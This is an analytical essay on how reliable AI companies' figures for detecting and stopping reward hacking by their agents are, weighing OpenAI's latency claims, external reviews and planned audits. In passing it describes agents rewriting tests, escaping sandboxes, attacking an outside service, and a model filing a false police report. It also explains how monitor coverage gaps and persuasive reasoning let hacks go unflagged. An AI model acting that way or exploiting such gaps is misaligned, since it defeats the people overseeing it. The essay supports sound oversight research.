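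Stopping an agent has other drawbacks that are harder to measure. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. Blocking also hides what the agent would have done next, and *How we measure alignment* lists this among the limits on what OpenAI can learn from real use. A developer who wants to study a hack therefore has some reason to let it continue in a sealed environment.

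Stronger containment makes a quick stop less critical. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has put its agents behind several barriers, including virtual machines and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. If those barriers hold, a 30-minute delay in stopping an agent during training mainly wastes computing time. They can't limit the harm from a delay in the same way when a coding agent has to work on a company's real systems.

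## How far a company's own detection figures can be trusted

OpenAI has published three figures that could each be read as the speed of its monitoring: 30 minutes in March 2026, 15 minutes for the September escape and 30 minutes for the replay of the July incident. All three may be accurate, but they measure different intervals, and none measures how often the monitors catch a hack.

### What a latency figure has to specify

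A company can truthfully report several different detection times for the same incident. Suppose an agent in a training run rewrites a test at 10:00 and escapes its sandbox at 10:40. A monitor flags the escape at 10:55, a person opens the alert at 11:10, and the run stops at 11:12. The company could report that it detected the escape in 15 minutes. Measured from the first hack, detection took 55 minutes and stopping the run took 72.

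A reader therefore needs to know which events mark the start and end of the reported time. The figure means little without the monitor's coverage, the number of hacks it missed and the number of false alerts. It also matters whether the case was live or replayed, who chose it and who checked the result. The table applies these questions to OpenAI's three figures.

| | March: 30 minutes | September: 15 minutes | Replay: 30 minutes |
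|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | End of the agent's session | Agent's escape to the internet | Agents' first exit from the sandbox |
| Clock stops | Monitor's review | Monitor's flag | Alert to the security team |
| Activity covered | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Every frontier reinforcement-learning run, as of October | One recorded incident |
| Hacks missed | Not published | Not published | Not published |
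| False alerts | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Live or replayed | Live, internal deployment | Live, training | Recording of an evaluation |
| Who chose the case | Nobody; the limit applied to all sessions | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Published outside check of the figure | None | None | None |

The March figure describes routine operation, so it is more representative than the September figure, which describes a single event. But the March measurement starts latest, so it leaves out any time the agent kept working after the hack. The September measurement starts much closer to the misbehaviour.

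Diario TI also reports that OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. This figure is easy to confuse with the September one, but it covers many alerts, so it is closer to a measure of normal performance. However, "usually" could mean 60% of alerts or 99%. The figure also leaves out hacks that no monitor recognises, because they never produce an alert.

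### The companies' best case

Nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated these figures, because the company holds the transcripts, the network logs and the record of when each alert went out. Some of that material contains security details and employees' work. Publishing exactly which traffic a monitor covers could also help an attacker, or a model, find the traffic it doesn't cover. Outsiders therefore have to rely to some extent on self-reported figures.

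A replay is also more realistic than a staged test. The July agents devised their own methods over several days, and a researcher would struggle to invent a record as long and messy as theirs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognise an artificial test and change its behaviour, and that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

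The effect doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. In a recent OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how they are being evaluated) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable evaluations. Models with better evaluation scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. A replay avoids the problem because the agents have already acted.

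The companies have also disclosed some of their own failures. OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack began where no misbehaviour monitor was running, and that it can't page people around the clock for most internal traffic. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company didn't detect this until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The false report isn't clearly reward hacking, but its disclosure suggests that Anthropic doesn't publish only flattering figures.

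This openness doesn't show that a company would also disclose failures that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI acknowledged its role, and outside researchers published the German wiki case first, so OpenAI could not have kept either incident secret for long. When an employee's agent quietly rewrites a test, there is no victim outside the company to report it.

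### Why one fast alert is not a detection rate

The September case shows that OpenAI's monitors can catch an escape within 15 minutes, but it is very little evidence of how often they do. If only one escape occurred, a monitor that catches just one in 20 would still have a 5% chance of catching it.

The evidence is weaker still because a company can choose which cases to publish. Suppose ten escapes occurred and the monitor had a 20% chance of catching each one within 15 minutes. If its errors were independent, the company would have an 89% chance of getting at least one fast detection to publish. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI chose the September case this way, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many other cases there were.

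One success is far weaker evidence of a monitor's detection rate than a long series of them. If a monitor caught 29 planted hacks in a row, an outsider could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of hacks resembling the planted ones, though not of other kinds. The tester would also know exactly when each planted hack began.

OpenAI has some of what it would need to measure how well its monitors work. It tests them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and it also lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a separate test in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models attack the containment around training. They try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Each attempt has a known starting time, so OpenAI could report how many its monitors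 detected and how long each detection took.

OpenAI has not published its monitors' detection rates. Diario TI notes that the company gave no figures even when it reported better detection by monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement could be from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most hacks undetected, or from 85% to 95%, which would leave few.

### What the replay leaves untested

OpenAI improved the monitors when it already knew what had gone wrong in July. A fairer test would freeze the monitors' settings, then run the monitors on an incident their developers had not studied.

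The replay also can't separate the benefit of newer monitors from the benefit of running any monitor on the evaluation. No misbehaviour monitor was running on it in July, so switching on the old one might have produced an alert within the first hour. If OpenAI replayed the same record with the version from early July, the difference between the two alert times would show how much the newer monitors had helped. If both versions raised the alert after 30 minutes, the important change would be that the evaluation was now monitored.

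The July incident was also unusually easy to notice because so many agents took part and wrote openly about it. The same monitor might be much worse at catching a single agent that edits one test and writes almost no reasoning.

### Misses make a monitor look faster

A company's average time to detection includes only the hacks that someone eventually found, so a monitor that misses many hacks can still look fast.

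Suppose a company's agents commit ten hacks. The monitor flags eight of them after 15 minutes, a person discovers the ninth after 72 days, and nobody ever finds the tenth. Until the ninth is found, the company can truthfully report an average detection latency of 15 minutes. After that, the average rises to about eight days, which still leaves out the tenth hack.

A better measure is the share of all hacks detected within a fixed time, with misses counted as failures. In this example, the monitor detected 80% within an hour. The calculation requires the total number of hacks, which a company knows for planted tests but not for ordinary work.

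One outside figure shows how strongly recall can affect delay. METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reported, according to Diario TI, that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. One explanation is that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor. In the March 2025 study, by contrast, access to the reasoning raised recall.

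If errors were independent, a monitor that flags 1% of suspicious actions would need an average of 100 such actions to raise its first alert, and one that flags 50% would need two. For an agent that takes one suspicious action a minute, the first alert would come after about 100 minutes at 1% and two minutes at 50%, although the software runs equally fast in both cases. In practice, the same persuasive explanation could fool the monitor every time, so the errors may not be independent and the delay at 1% could be much longer.

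### The outside review of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of a three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA, they estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents based on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring before 21 July.

In March, OpenAI had reported that its system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Both figures could be correct. The March figure described the previous five months, when GPT-5.4 Thinking was among OpenAI's most powerful models. The review's estimate was for a later system and stronger models, and it covered agent traffic in general rather than only coding.

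Both could be right. If, for example, coding made up 80% of all agent traffic and the monitor covered 99.9% of coding traffic but nothing else, its overall coverage would be about 80%, which is within the reviewers' range. Alternatively, coverage of coding may have fallen after March. There isn't enough information in the published figures to tell which explanation is correct.

The share of traffic that the monitor actually examined may also have been lower, because "eligible" presumably means only that the monitor was meant to examine it. Coverage of 94% leaves 6% of the traffic outside the system, while coverage of 75% leaves 25%. A monitor that catches 80% of the hacks in the traffic it reads would catch about 75% of all hacks at the higher coverage and 60% at the lower, assuming that hacks are equally common in the uncovered traffic.

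The reviewers had much more access than an outsider normally gets. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to the company's internal code, the monitor's prompts and configuration, and internal documentation, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly aimed to estimate how much agent activity the system monitored and to assess whether agents could, in principle, disable or subvert it. They didn't evaluate the changes OpenAI was making at the time, so their review can't confirm the speed of the system that the company described a week later.

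The evaluators' full 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that the pilot wasn't intended to make the system fully transparent to the public.

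Earlier reviews gave readers an assurance that the October summary lacks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where marked in the text. Wijk and colleagues made a similar statement in their August investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Such statements assure readers that the missing details wouldn't overturn the published conclusions, though they don't reveal what those details are.

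The reviewers also had no evidence of their own that the vulnerabilities had been fixed. On 22 October, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting safeguards in live use, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified this. METR changed its notice on 29 October. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now said it had fixed most of the vulnerabilities and was still working on one.

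The correction is small, and one unfinished repair may matter little. But news reports had already repeated the stronger claim, and readers could learn of the mistake only because the people involved corrected it. A second visit to test the repairs would have given direct evidence. Likewise, a company may sincerely believe its latency figure, but outsiders still need a way to test it.

Outside evidence on the other companies is also limited. METR's David Rein spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring in March. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards. It also noted that human review ran days behind, so a response can come long after a monitor raises a flag. Diario TI found no published outside review of Google DeepMind's system as of 30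 October. In both METR reviews that directly tested monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company could redact confidential material before publication.

### Processing speed and the claims of sellers

A company that buys fast monitoring software can still get late alerts. Suppose a seller advertises a check that takes 50 milliseconds per step. That figure covers only the time the software needs to process a step after receiving it. It doesn't include the time before the step reaches the monitor, and it doesn't measure whether the monitor will recognise the hack.

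Some hacks become recognisable only after several steps. If an agent takes one step every ten seconds and the monitor needs 40 steps to recognise the hack, the alert comes about six and a half minutes after the first step. Cutting the monitor's processing time from 50 milliseconds to 5 would make almost no difference. Reading the logs in one batch each night would add hours, but the seller could still truthfully advertise a processing time of 50 milliseconds.

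Research papers contain similar figures. Advani's classifier took 1 millisecond and Jiang and colleagues' detector took 8 milliseconds, but these are processing times from evaluations, not response times in production.

Processing speed affects how much a company can monitor. Ten million trajectories of 50 steps each contain 500 million steps. At 50 milliseconds per step, one machine would need about 289 days to read them all, so the company would need roughly ten machines to finish in a month. A check that took two seconds per step would need 40 times as many. A faster monitor may therefore cover more trajectories and catch hacks in those a slower one would not have reached.

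Companies that sell AI security services have published useful evidence about how often agents cheat, including Dreadnode's study of cybersecurity tasks and Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models. Both studies measured agents' behaviour in evaluations, so they don't show how quickly a product would stop an agent in production.

No seller or AI developer appears to have published independently checked figures for how long it takes to detect or stop reward hacking in production.

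Buyers are in a better position than readers of OpenAI's reports, though, because they hold their own logs and can run their own tests. At the invented support desk, the company could have a test agent falsely close a ticket as a duplicate at 09:00 without opening the older ticket. It could then record when the alert arrived and when the agent lost the ability to close tickets. Repeating this with different hacks and some real duplicates would give the company a detection rate, a false-positive rate and both delays. It should not show the seller the test cases until the product's settings are final.

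### What promised audits would cover

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the arrangements.

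| Assessor | Main task | Possible evidence about latency |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Whether the relevant reasoning is detectable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including cases that monitors may have missed | Missed cases, and possibly delays |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations carried out after training | Little |
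| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing models' internal activity | Possibly, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment is the most promising for the questions in this section. METR will have access to samples of the run's trajectories and to its monitoring records. If both have reliable timestamps, METR could compare when the misbehaviour began with when a monitor flagged it. It could also begin to estimate the monitors' recall by finding cases they missed. But measuring this delay isn't one of the assessment's stated aims, and the results would apply to training rather than production.

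OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the summer's review, but the two have not settled its scope. A commitment to plant hacks and measure how long the response takes would suit this assessment.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer's review, in which the reviewers couldn't independently disclose redactions.

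Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, which could limit what it reports about response times. Logs can show when an alert went out and when a run stopped, but they may not show why nobody acted in between. After the alert of 27 June, for example, on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. If OpenAI declined to confirm such an account, Apollo could, under its terms, disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings.

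thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more.

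OpenAI also has internal oversight. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model is safe enough for the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Both bodies can see material that outsiders can't, but they belong to the organisation whose figures they would be checking.

Required audits will come later, with those in Illinois due from 2028. What they reveal about latency will depend on what the auditors have to check. An audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan can test response times only if the plan sets limits on them. An auditor could measure almost nothing against a promise to "monitor agents and respond promptly", but could check the logs against a promise that a person will open every critical alert within 15 minutes and that an unanswered alert will stop the agent after 30. The auditor would still need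 planted tests to find hacks that never produced an alert.
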